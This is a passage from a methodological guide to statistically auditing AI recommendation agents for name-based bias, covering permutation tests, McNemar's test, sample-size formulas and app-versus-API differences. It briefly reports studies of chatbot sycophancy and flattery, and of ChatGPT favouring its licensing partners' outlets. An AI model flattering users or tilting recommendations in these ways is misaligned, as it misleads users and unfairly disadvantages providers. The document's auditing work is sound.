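Besides refusals, another reason to keep the wording identical is that a stray word can change the recommendations more than the cue does. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between recommended brands in about 6,000 repeats of identical prompts and about 6,000 runs of reworded ones. The overlap was 0.50 to 0.61 for identical prompts and 0.29 after cosmetic changes, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM" (customer-management software). Raising the models' reasoning effort barely changed either figure.

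Mixing the versions throughout the test guards against changes in the system or the web while it runs. If an auditor sends every request under name A in the morning and every request under name B in the afternoon, a directory that goes offline at noon will look like discrimination. An auditor could follow *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, which made three passes through its questions and reshuffled the order before each one. For the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, it opened a new logged-out browser profile for every question and routed all requests through addresses in the Netherlands. Without fresh sessions, an assistant may answer the second request differently only because it remembers the first.

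Sending identical requests as a control predates AI assistants. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes how Guha and colleagues tested whether Google's advertisements depended on a user's profile. They posed as one profile twice and as a second profile once. If the advertisements changed more between profiles than between the two runs of the first profile, they attributed the excess to the profile. Comparing against a repeat run is sound, but a single repeat is a poor measure of noise. If the profile has no effect, either comparison is about equally likely to show the larger difference, so a single round would raise a false alarm about half the time.

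Each item in the codebook needs its own control because some vary more than others when the same question is repeated. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* sent each question three times. For 11% to 13% of questions, some answers named a product and others did not, while for 27% to 40%, some answers called a product the best and others did not. A difference in "best" labels between two users is therefore weaker evidence of unequal treatment than an equally large difference in whether they received a recommendation.

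Jack, Lehman and colleagues compared brand recommendations within and between conditions in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026). They put one of ten descriptions of the user, such as a solo founder or a British small-business owner, before the same commercial questions and ran each combination ten times. The table gives the average overlap of the recommended brands.

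| Model | Same user description | Different descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high reasoning | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The left-hand column shows that repetition alone replaces a large part of the list, so an auditor who saw only the right-hand column might overestimate the effect of the description. The description accounts for the gap of 0.12 to 0.20 between the columns. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers compared two halves of five runs each for the same description and full sets of ten for different ones, and larger sets usually overlap more. The gap also isn't unequal treatment, because a solo founder and the purchasing manager of a large company need different software.

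### The permutation test

An auditor can find out how large a gap chance would produce by shuffling the labels. If the cue has no effect, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary, and any other way of assigning them to the same answers was equally likely. A permutation test recalculates the gap under the other assignments. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a gap at least as large as the real one, which is the probability of seeing such a gap if the cue has no effect.

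For example, two users with different names ask for a roofer three times each, and every answer names two of five firms:

- User A: Ace and Birch; Ace and Birch; Ace and Cole.
- User B: Dunn and Elm; Dunn and Elm; Cole and Dunn.

The Jaccard overlap of two such answers is 1 if they name the same two firms, 1/3 if they share one, and 0 if they share none. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compare two conditions with the formula

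gap = ½ (average overlap within A + average overlap within B) − average overlap between A and B

A gap of zero means that answers to different users are as alike as repeated answers to the same user. The three overlaps within A are 1, 1/3 and 1/3, which average 0.56, and the average within B is the same. Only one of the nine comparisons between A and B has a shared firm (Cole), so the average between them is 0.04. The gap is 0.56 − 0.04 = 0.52.

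There are ten ways to divide six answers into two groups of three. One is the real division. The other nine give these gaps:

| Gap | Number of divisions |
|---|---|
| 0.52 (the real one) | 1 |
| 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 4 |
| −0.22 | 4 |

Only one of the ten ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three reaches 0.52, so the p-value is 1/10. This is above the usual threshold of 1/20, even though the two users received almost entirely different firms. With only three answers per user, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/10.

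Testing more requests solves the problem. Suppose the same users also ask about gutters, and the real division again gives the largest gap. The auditor shuffles the labels separately within each request, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 combinations. Only the real one has the largest gap in both requests, so the p-value is now 1/100. Shuffling within each request exchanges only answers to the same question, which keeps the ordinary difference between an answer about roofs and an answer about gutters from adding noise to the calculation.

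With ten answers per user, there are 92,378 possible divisions for one request, so a computer usually tries a random sample of them. Rauba and colleagues calculate the p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value counts the real division of the answers along with the shuffled ones, so the p-value can never be zero. The answers should be shuffled rather than the overlap scores, because the scores aren't independent evidence. Six answers produce fifteen scores, and each answer contributes to five of them. To test one firm, an auditor can use the same procedure with the difference between the firm's two inclusion rates in place of the overlap.

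Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether engines answer differently in Germany and the United States. They ran 200 prompts on three engines, 50 times per country, and compared the answers using a similarity score that gives more weight to the top of the list. The average gap between countries was small, but it exceeded 0.10 in 42 of the 600 combinations of prompt and engine. With 600 comparisons, some gaps that large could have arisen by chance, so they shuffled the country labels within each combination 200 times. No gap exceeded 0.10 in any shuffle.

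A permutation test assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if the cue had no effect. Sending all the A requests first breaks this assumption, because the two groups then differ in time as well as in the cue. Randomizing the order of requests avoids this problem. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues had not synchronized their batches for the two countries, so they checked whether the gap was larger for batches run hours apart, and it wasn't. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, ran simulated web users in batches and compared only users who had run at the same time, because the available ads kept changing and the simulated users could interfere with one another.

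The test can detect only differences that its measure captures. Jaccard overlap ignores order, price and tone, so the auditor should also test an outcome with a clear direction, such as average price.

Placebos and planted differences are also useful checks. Rauba and colleagues asked models for advice on a patient's heart-disease risk, changing some details that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's name, and others that should, such as cholesterol. If the model and the test are both good, the test would flag many of the second kind of change and few of the first. An auditor testing recommendations of roofers could similarly include a pair in which one user asks for slate and the other for metal.

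### Did the name cause this omission?

Suppose the auditor has established that the firm's inclusion rate is 40% under name A and 30% under name B. The real owner, who has name B, asks the agent for a roofer, and her firm is missing from the results. The chance that her name is the reason is lower than most people would guess.

Each answer belongs to one of four types, depending on what the agent would have done under each name on that occasion. It would have named the firm under either name, under A only, under B only, or under neither. Call the shares of these types e, a, b and n. The test reveals two facts about them:

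- e + a = 40%, the inclusion rate under A
- e + b = 30%, the inclusion rate under B

Subtracting one from the other gives a − b = 10%. The name caused an omission only in "A only" answers. The agent omits the firm in 70% of answers under name B, so the probability that the name caused a particular one of those omissions is a / 70%.

If name B never helps the firm, b is zero and a is 10%, so the probability is 10/70, or 14%. Without that assumption, b can be larger, and a rises with it to at most 40%, the rate at which the agent names the firm under A. At that limit the probability is 40/70, or 57%. The table shows both extremes, and both fit the test results perfectly.

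| What the agent would have done | Name B never helps | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Named the firm under either name | 30% | 0% |
| Named it under A only | 10% | 40% |
| Named it under B only | 0% | 30% |
| Named it under neither | 60% | 30% |

More repetitions make the 40% and the 30% more precise, but they can't narrow the range of 14% to 57%, because nobody can observe the same answer under both names. The upper limit is hard to believe, since the agent would have to name the firm under B only when it would have left it out under A. The true figure is probably closer to 14%, though the test doesn't prove that.

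The owner can't show from these two rates alone that her name probably caused this particular omission. Even if the agent never named the firm under name B, the name would explain only 40% of the omissions, since the firm would have been left out the other 60% of the time anyway. Whether a court would accept a claim on this basis depends on standing and proof, but the rates support claims about many answers better than claims about one.

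Her position is much stronger over many answers. In 1,000 requests, the firm would appear about 300 times instead of 400, a net loss of about 100 recommendations. If she knows of twenty independent omissions, and there is at least a 1 in 7 chance that her name caused each one, the chance that it caused at least one is at least 95% (1 − (6/7)^20), though she can't tell which.

An auditor should report the gap for each request as well as the average, because an average can hide large differences between requests. Suppose the auditor uses ten requests. In nine of them, the agent names the firm a third of the time under either name. In the tenth, it always names the firm under name A and never under name B. The averages are 40% and 30%, but the name caused every omission in the tenth request and none in the others. Real systems are sometimes this consistent. In the data of Busch-Geertsema and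 colleagues, 315 of the 1,200 groups of 50 runs always put the same item first. When they asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time and Perplexity never mentioned it.

The developer could also replay the answer with only the owner's name changed and see whether the firm appeared. It would need to have stored the random numbers and search results behind the answer, and to use repeatable arithmetic like that of Thinking Machines. This arithmetic is slower: in the company's test with a small model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the repeatable method and 26 seconds without it. An outside auditor can't replay answers this way, because no public assistant lets users fix all of these inputs.

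### Is a tilt a kind of treatment?

Someone could object that a difference in probabilities isn't discrimination, because discrimination happens to a person on a particular occasion. If name B never helps, it makes no difference in nine answers out of ten, and nobody can identify the tenth. On this view, the firm had a chance of being recommended every time, and many other firms were also left out.

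But on every occasion, the firm had a smaller chance of being recommended because of its owner's name. A raffle organizer who gives one entrant forty tickets and another thirty has treated them unequally, whoever wins. By the same reasoning as the objection, a landlord who rolled a die for each Black applicant and turned the applicant away on a six would have done nothing to most of them, but few people would accept the die as a defense.

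In Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment, the callback rate was 9.65% for résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding names. By the same arithmetic, the chance that an African-American-sounding name caused a particular rejection was between 3% (3.2/93.55) and 10% (9.65/93.55), lower than in the roofing example. The experiment still found discrimination, because the callback rates differed. Datta and colleagues likewise treated a difference in frequency as evidence suggestive of discrimination when simulated men saw advertisements for a career coach promising large salaries more often than simulated women did.

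A defender of the objection can reply that the résumé study covered many employers. Some may have rejected every Black applicant, so the small average difference could come from clear cases of discrimination that the researchers couldn't identify, while an agent's tilt might include no clear cases. This distinction matters, but it also counts against the objection. A single system answers every request, so its tilt belongs to one decision-maker, and the developer can measure and correct it, which no one could do for all the employers in Boston and Chicago.

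Datta and colleagues concede that people may disagree about whether their finding is discrimination in the moral sense, and they couldn't tell whether Google or the advertisers had caused it. The size of a tilt also matters. With a tilt of half a percentage point, a firm eligible for a hundred requests a year would lose about one mention every two years. Across a million requests, the same tilt would move 5,000 mentions from one group of owners to another.

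## How large a test must be

The third premise also requires a test large enough for the auditor to distinguish a real difference from chance. The size needed depends mostly on how small a difference they want to detect. They need a few hundred pairs of answers to detect a ten-point gap in inclusion rates, but about 150,000 to detect a half-point gap.

### McNemar's test

The usual test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs, because the others can't show which name did better. Let n10 be the number of pairs in which the agent names the firm only under name A, and n01 the number in which it names the firm only under name B. If the name makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, so the two counts should be about equal. The test statistic is

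z = (n10 − n01) / √(n10 + n01)

Chance alone produces a value beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time.

Suppose an auditor sends 100 pairs of roofing requests, and the agent names the firm 40 times under A and 30 times under B. If it names the firm only under A in 28 pairs and only under B in 18, z is 10/√46 = 1.47 and the p-value is 0.14. If those counts are 15 and 5, z is 10/√20 = 2.24 and the p-value is 0.025. The gap is ten points both times, but fewer pairs differ in the second case, so chance alone is less likely to produce a gap that large.

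With counts this small, the p-value depends noticeably on the version of the test. For 15 against 5, the exact version gives 0.041, and the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 0.027. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the mid-p version detects differences almost as often as the simple formula, while the exact version does so considerably less often.

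An analysis that ignores the pairing can miss a difference that McNemar's test finds. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026) searched for biases that seven models did not mention in their reasoning about job, loan and university applications. The models judged two versions of each application, and McNemar's test identified 52 biases, averaging 3.4 percentage points. But for 17 of the 52, the reported confidence interval includes zero. One model, for example, favored African-American names by 3.3 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.8. The researchers calculated these intervals with a method for two unrelated samples. Between 5% and 20% of their pairs were discordant. At those rates, a paired interval from 1,000 pairs would extend only 1.4 to 2.8 points either side of the estimate.

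### The sample-size formula

An auditor can calculate the number of pairs needed with a formula that Connor published in 1987 and that tools such as *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* still use:

n = [z(α/2)·√(p10 + p01) + z(β)·√(p10 + p01 − d²)]² / d²

- n is the number of pairs.
- p10 is the probability that the agent names the firm under A only, and p01 the probability that it names the firm under B only.
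- d is p10 − p01, which equals the difference between the two inclusion rates.
- z(α/2) is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level.
- z(β) is 0.84 for 80% power.

The first term in the brackets sets how far the result must lie from zero to count as significant. The second adds the distance needed for a true difference of size d to give a significant result 80% of the time.

Suppose the true inclusion rates are 40% under A and 30% under B, and the two answers in a pair are independent. Then p10 is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, p01 is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and d is 0.10. The formula gives

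n = [1.96 × √0.46 + 0.84 × √0.45]² / 0.01 = 359

Pairing does not reduce the number of answers needed in this case, since two unrelated batches would need 356 each. It does reduce the number when the two answers in a pair tend to agree. If only 20% of pairs are discordant, p10 is 0.15, p01 is 0.05, and 155 pairs are enough.

| True inclusion rates | Discordant pairs | Pairs needed | Answers needed |
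|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 30% | 20% | 155 | 310 |
| 40% and 30% | 46% (independent answers) | 359 | 718 |
| 40% and 35% | 47% (independent answers) | 1,474 | 2,948 |
| 40% and 39% | 48% (independent answers) | 37,516 | 75,032 |

Because d² is in the denominator, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Answers in a pair agree more often if the auditor uses many different requests. For example, an agent might name the firm almost every time for slate roofs and almost never for flat ones, whoever owns it. Some interfaces let the auditor set the seed, the number that starts the model's random draws. In Young and Matthews's pain audit, using the same seed for both answers made them noticeably more alike for most models that answered without reasoning first, but not for any that reasoned at length. Public assistants don't let users set a seed, so an auditor testing them can rely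 only on the shared request.

The share of discordant pairs is unknown before the test. An auditor can estimate it with a small pilot or assume that the two answers in each pair are independent, which is usually the cautious choice. Connor's formula is also fairly cautious. According to the documentation for SAS, a statistics package, a rival formula tends to be slightly more accurate but can underestimate the number of pairs needed.

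A test that is too small usually misses a real difference, and when it does find one, it overestimates its size. With 100 pairs, about 46 of them discordant, the observed gap must be at least 13 points to be significant, so the test can detect a true ten-point gap only when the observed gap is too large.

### Repetitions of one request

The formula assumes that each pair is independent evidence. Pairs that repeat the same request are not independent if the owner's name affects the agent's answers more in some requests than in others. Twenty pairs about storm damage show precisely how the name affects answers about storm damage, but they provide little evidence of how it affects answers about gutters.

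For each pair, let the difference be 1 if the agent names the firm under A only, −1 if under B only, and 0 otherwise. Let m be the number of pairs per request and r the correlation between these differences within one request. The auditor must multiply the number of pairs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With r = 0.3 and 20 repetitions, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The auditor needs 359 × 6.7 = 2,405 pairs, which takes 121 requests and 4,840 answers. With three repetitions, the design effect is 1.6, and the auditor needs 192 requests but only 1,152 answers.

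| Pairs per request | Requests if r = 0.1 | Answers | Requests if r = 0.3 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 359 | 718 | 359 | 718 |
| 3 | 144 | 864 | 192 | 1,152 |
| 20 | 53 | 2,120 | 121 | 4,840 |
| 100 | 40 | 8,000 | 111 | 22,200 |

An auditor should therefore spend the budget on more requests before more repetitions. Ibrahim and Zaki paid about eight cents per answer with web search on. At that price, the design with three repetitions costs about $95 and the one with twenty about $390. The cheaper design requires the auditor to write 71 more requests, which is probably a day's work. A single repetition would be cheaper still but would leave no identical-request control. Three repetitions are too few to show which requests have a large gap, so the auditor can collect fresh answers for any that look unusual.

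Beyond a certain point, extra repetitions add almost nothing. However often the auditor repeats a request, the answers count as at most 1/r independent pairs, which is 3.3 when r is 0.3. An auditor with only 50 requests would then have the equivalent of at most 167 pairs, and could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about 15 points. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for people's ratings of AI answers. But it found that clustering caused almost no loss of information in votes from Arena, a site where people compare models, because few votes shared a prompt.

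Published measurements of this correlation vary widely. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Gemini models, analyzed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.17, so the design effect was 5.15 and the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones. The published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between one and two independent ones.

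These figures describe the answers, while r in a paired test describes the gap between two answers. Pairing cancels anything about a request that affects both answers equally. If the name lowered the firm's chances by exactly ten points in every request, r would be zero, and repeating a request would be as informative as adding a new one. The earlier example, in which nine requests showed no gap and a tenth showed a gap of 100 points, gives an r of about 0.18. A value of 0.3 is therefore cautious, and a pilot can show whether it is too cautious.

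An auditor who repeats requests must also count consistently. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a developer that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported problems with 4 of the prompts. Readers can estimate from this that between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts cause problems. They can't estimate the share of responses with problems, which is what users would experience, because the developer didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were affected.

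### Requests, names and providers

The auditor also has to decide what counts as one piece of evidence, called the unit of inference, and this depends on the claim. The auditor needs many requests to claim that an agent disfavors a firm under name B across the questions homeowners ask, many names to claim that it disfavors names that signal an ethnic group, and many providers to claim that it disfavors a group's businesses.

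Part of Young and Matthews's second study had too few cases to pass its strictest significance threshold, however biased the model. It reused the six medical cases from their first study, each repeated several times. The researchers averaged the differences within each case and applied a sign-flip test. If identity has no effect, each case's average difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test compares the real result with those from every possible combination of signs. Six cases have 64 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. The researchers made seven comparisons per model, so the strictest threshold was 0.05/7, or 0.007. Passing it would have required at least nine cases. The researchers based their main conclusions on another set of 50 cases.

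The number of names also limits a test. With five matched pairs of names, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.063, even if the agent favors the first name in every pair. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a startup-funding audit, made 5,400 calls per model and round but used only 36 founder names. One change between rounds was significant when the analysis used calls as the unit (p = 0.029) but not when it used names (p = 0.585).

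Making more calls per name can't make up for testing too few names. Suppose names within a group differ in their true inclusion rates by a standard deviation of three points. With ten names per group, that variation alone gives the difference between the groups a standard error of 1.3 points, so the test can't reliably detect a gap below about 3.8 points. Forty names per group would lower that limit to 1.9 points.

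Most audits vary requests, names and profiles at the same time. A mixed model can handle all three. This is a regression that estimates the average effect of the group while allowing each request, name and profile to have a rate of its own. For example:

log odds of inclusion = average + effect of group + request + name + profile

The statistical model should let both the overall inclusion rate and the size of the group's effect vary by request. Auditors can easily leave out the second, but the model then treats the effect as the same in every request, and repetitions will again look like independent evidence.

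Mixed models can also give unexpectedly wide confidence intervals. When Vohra and Ravikiran enlarged their set of hiring rankings, they had four times as many data, but the mixed model's interval was five times wider than the original. The model had attributed the variation to individual names, which it could not separate from race. The interval narrowed as expected when the researchers switched to a simpler regression that grouped the errors by set of candidates. An auditor can check any mixed model by averaging the gaps for each request and applying the sign-flip test to those averages.

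### Many comparisons

An auditor who compares three ethnic groups with a fourth on all eight items in the codebook makes 24 comparisons. If the agent treats everyone equally and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%.

Three corrections are common. Suppose four comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040.

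- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Only the first p-value is below 0.0125.
- **Holm** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The first two pass.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** finds the highest-ranked p-value that is at most its rank times 0.05/4, and accepts it and all the smaller ones. All four pass, because 0.040 is below 0.05.

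Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false finding. Holm never finds less than Bonferroni, so it is the better of the two. Benjamini-Hochberg is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of findings that are false. It suits an auditor who screens many agents and will retest any that look suspicious. An auditor who intends to accuse a particular developer should use Holm.

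The result also depends on which comparisons the auditor groups together when correcting for multiple testing. In Young and Matthews's audit, 25 differences had p-values below 0.05. Six remained significant after a Holm correction within families of seven comparisons, but none did after a correction across the whole study. An auditor who chose the family after seeing these results could therefore report either six significant differences or none.

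Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a test less sensitive. Detecting the ten-point gap between 40% and 30% takes 359 pairs with one comparison and about 700 with a Bonferroni correction for 24 comparisons. Arcuschin and colleagues tested between 30 and 190 possible biases per model. They calculate that with 1,600 pairs, 20% of them discordant, the smallest detectable difference is 3.1 points at the ordinary significance threshold and 4.6 points at a threshold of 0.001.

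An auditor can avoid most of this problem by naming one comparison in advance as the primary test and using the others to suggest future tests. Combining data also helps. Before running their physician audit, Gillani and Baig simulated its precision and found that no single model would provide enough data to detect plausible effects of gender or ethnicity. They therefore pooled the data from all seven models, which let them detect differences of less than one point, but only in the average across models.

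Auditors can also go wrong by inferring that two gaps differ because only one is statistically significant. *PowerBench* (2026), an audit of how models respond to requests that would shift power, had 576 prompts in its main condition and 192 in its control, and it acknowledges that an effect of the same size could be significant in the first and not in the second. With 576 independent pairs, an auditor would detect a gap between 40% and 30% about 94% of the time, and with 192 pairs about 53%. So an agent's bias may be no weaker for accountants than for roofers even if it is significant only for roofers. The auditor has to test the difference between the two gaps directly.

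### Planning and stopping

The auditor should record all these choices in a dated plan before collecting any data. The plan should list the requests, the names, the primary outcome, the unit of inference, the number of answers, the correction and the rules for excluding answers. Extra data are acceptable if the auditor discloses them. Vohra and Ravikiran enlarged their hiring test after seeing the first estimate, disclosed that they had done so, and kept the new data out of their 36 planned comparisons.

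Small technical choices can change whether a result counts as significant. While testing their software, Young and Matthews looked at partial results and saw one corrected p-value move from 0.064 to 0.044, although its data had not changed. The program used one shared sequence of random sign patterns for all comparisons, so adding a new model changed the patterns for the others. The researchers then gave each comparison its own sequence and increased the number of patterns from 10,000 to 200,000.

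Checking results as they arrive and stopping when the difference becomes significant raises the chance of a false alarm. With four checks at the 5% level, that chance is about 13%. A stopping rule avoids this increase by requiring stronger evidence at the earlier checks. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, with four evenly spaced checks, the auditor stops early only if the p-value is below 0.00005 at the first, 0.004 at the second or 0.019 at the third. The threshold at the last check is 0.043, so the rule barely reduces the power of the full test.

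An auditor can also stop a test when it has become very unlikely to find a significant difference. Arcuschin and colleagues started with 200 applications and roughly doubled the number at each stage. They used an O'Brien-Fleming rule, and dropped a possible bias if its estimated chance of reaching significance fell below 1%. Together these rules saved about a third of the calls. But an auditor who drops a comparison for this reason has not shown equal treatment, because the test ended before it could rule out a meaningful gap.

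### What a null result supports

A non-significant result is informative only if the test could have found a difference that matters. The minimum detectable difference shows whether it could. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, it is about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimated gap. The standard error must be calculated from the unit of inference, because treating every answer as a separate unit makes the test look more sensitive than it is. In Young and Matthews's first study, the minimum detectable difference in opioid recommendations was at most 14 percentage points with pairs as the unit. With the six cases as the unit, the confidence intervals extended as far as 25 points.

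To claim equal treatment, the auditor needs an equivalence test, usually done as two one-sided tests. With a margin of five points, the auditor tests whether the true gap is above −5 and whether it is below +5. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the gap is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

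The table shows four possible results of the roofing test, assuming that pairs are independent and that 46% are discordant in the first row and 48% in the others.

| Pairs | Observed gap | p-value for any difference | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | 10 points | 0.005 | 4.2 to 15.8 | There is a gap, but it may be smaller than the margin |
| 359 | 1 point | 0.78 | −5.0 to 7.0 | Inconclusive |
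| 1,645 | 1 point | 0.56 | −1.8 to 3.8 | Any gap is smaller than the margin |
| 20,000 | 1.5 points | 0.002 | 0.7 to 2.3 | There is a gap, and it is smaller than the margin |

The second row describes many published findings of "no bias". The test was large enough to detect a ten-point gap, but it can't rule out a six-point gap.

Showing equality takes far more data than detecting a large gap. If the true rates are both 40%, an auditor needs 1,645 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below five points. The formula is

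n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (p10 + p01) / margin²

with p10 + p01 = 0.48. With the 1.5-point margin that Gillani and Baig used, the same calculation gives about 18,300 pairs.

An equivalence test can also succeed because the rates are close to 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for a gap in one direction. In 9 of the 17 model configurations that answered Young and Matthews's 50 main cases, the model offered opioids to at least 95% of the white male patients. No other group could have had a much higher rate, so a small gap is weak evidence of equal treatment. Similarly, an agent that names a roofing firm in 1% of answers under both names will pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin, but it would also pass if it never named the firm under name B.

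### The objection that any difference becomes significant

A developer could object that no two names have exactly the same effect on a model, so a test with enough calls will make any agent look biased.

The first part of the objection is right. In the last row of the table, a gap of 1.5 points is highly significant. But a p-value measures only how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. If the auditor set a five-point margin beforehand, the same 20,000 pairs favor the developer because they show that the gap is smaller than the margin. Under this rule, more data make a false accusation less likely.

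The auditor can also test whether the gap is larger than the margin. If the true rates are 40% and 30%, about 1,110 pairs give an 80% chance of showing that the gap exceeds five points. The usual test needs only 359 pairs, but this stricter test would be a fairer basis for an accusation.

Many tiny "significant" differences also come from counting calls as if they were independent. Suppose an auditor sends 50 requests 1,000 times under each name. If r is 0.1, the 50,000 pairs provide only as much information as about 500 independent pairs. An auditor who ignored this would call a gap of 0.6 points significant, when the true margin of error is about six points. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which had about two billion data points, avoided this problem by calculating one average score for each entity (the person or thing whose name it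 varied) and testing those averages.

Somebody still has to choose the margin, and statistics can't determine the right one. A developer will prefer a wide margin, while an owner who loses one recommendation in twenty may think five percentage points is far too generous. Young and Matthews used a margin of one point on the ten-point pain scale, half of what doctors regard as a meaningful change for a patient, and acknowledged that this was generous for measuring bias. All their differences in pain ratings passed. For the share of patients offered an opioid, 229 of 238 differences passed with a margin of ten percentage points, but only 170 with a margin of five.

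They also reported the smallest margin at which every difference would pass, which was 16.3 points for opioid offers. An auditor of recommendations should do the same, so that a regulator or firm that rejects the auditor's margin can apply its own.

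## Whether the test describes the system people use

The argument's fourth premise is that the auditor tested the system people use now. One product name can cover several systems, and companies change them, so even a careful test can describe a system that few people use.

Most people use an app, the website or phone program where they type a question. The company adds hidden instructions to the question, chooses which model answers, and may search the web or filter the result. Developers and many researchers use the API, which lets their own software send questions and set some of these options. Both run on some version of a model, with an identifier such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The app can also answer differently for someone who has signed in and used it for months, because it may draw on saved facts and past chats. An auditor who reports that "ChatGPT left the firm out" could be describing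 any of these systems.

Most published tests use the API. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise the user too much. In 96% of them, researchers tested models mainly through APIs. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, most research on AI product recommendations does the same.

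### The app against the API

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* tested both chatbot apps and their APIs. It used 117 product questions that real people had typed to chatbots, with the original spelling. In September 2026 the researchers asked each question three times under five conditions: the ChatGPT app, the ChatGPT API, the Gemini app, the Gemini API, and the AI Overviews in Google's search results. The 1,755 attempts produced 1,536 responses. Most of the missing responses were AI Overviews, which the researchers could recover for only 134 of 351 searches.

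As soon as an app had answered, the software sent the same question to the matching API. The median delay was 0.17 seconds and the longest was 0.28, so changes on the web between the two requests can explain very little of any difference between the answers. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of answers to the same question.

| What the pairs have in common | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
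|---|---|---|---|
| Products named, two answers from the app | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| Websites cited, two answers from the app | 0.260 | 0.298 | 0.459 |
| Websites cited, two answers from the API | 0.379 | 0.430 | – |
| Websites cited, one answer from each | 0.120 | 0.148 | – |

The product figures are somewhat too low because the software counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. The websites cited by the app and the API differ by more than variation between repeated runs explains. The gap is about 0.20 for ChatGPT and 0.22 for Gemini, using the earlier formula of average overlap within each condition minus overlap between them. The app and the API had no cited website in common in 61% of the ChatGPT pairs and 43% of the Gemini pairs.

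The APIs and apps also cited different kinds of website. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often than the app did, while the app cited reviewers such as TechRadar and Tom's Guide more often. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its app to cite YouTube and 29 points more likely to cite Reddit.

An auditor who compares two systems' sources must also compare them at the same stage, either pages found or pages cited. ChatGPT's API cited, on average, less than a tenth of the pages it found, so comparing all the pages one system found with those another cited would show a large difference even if the systems were identical.

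The audit compared the websites that the app and the API cited but not the products they named, and two answers can cite different reviews and still recommend the same phone. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the app and the API used the same model, because the logged-out ChatGPT site didn't show which model was answering. When asked, ChatGPT named the model the researchers were using through the API, but a chatbot's answer to that question is weak evidence.

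News is a useful test case because the websites an answer cites are also the providers competing to be included. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* found that ChatGPT's website favored mainstream outlets and publishers with licensing agreements, while the API favored encyclopedias and lesser-known sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers in German-speaking countries. Two outlets owned by Axel Springer, a publisher that licenses content to OpenAI, made up about 13% of references on the website and 2% through the API. One of them, welt.de, was the most cited source on the website and ranked 61st through the API. An auditor using only the API would have found little evidence that ChatGPT favors its licensing partners.

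### Whether settings can close the gap

An auditor could try to configure the API to behave like the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried this with versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They first sent the same questions from nine standard tests to seven apps and their APIs within seconds of each other. The APIs' answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. They were also more consistent. Two answers to the same question agreed in 96.9% of cases for the APIs and 94.8% for the apps.

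The researchers then added the apps' hidden instructions to the API requests, using versions circulated online. This made the API about as inconsistent as the app, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, hardly changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature and related settings had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight experiments. The circulated instructions may be incomplete or out of date, so a developer could perhaps reproduce its own app more closely than an outsider can.

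One of the nine tests measures social bias. Through the API, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored slightly better on it than GPT 5.3 Instant (92.8% against 91.5%), but in the app it scored worse (90.8% against 93.9%). These differences are small, but a buyer who used the API scores to choose the less biased model would have chosen the one that did worse in the app.

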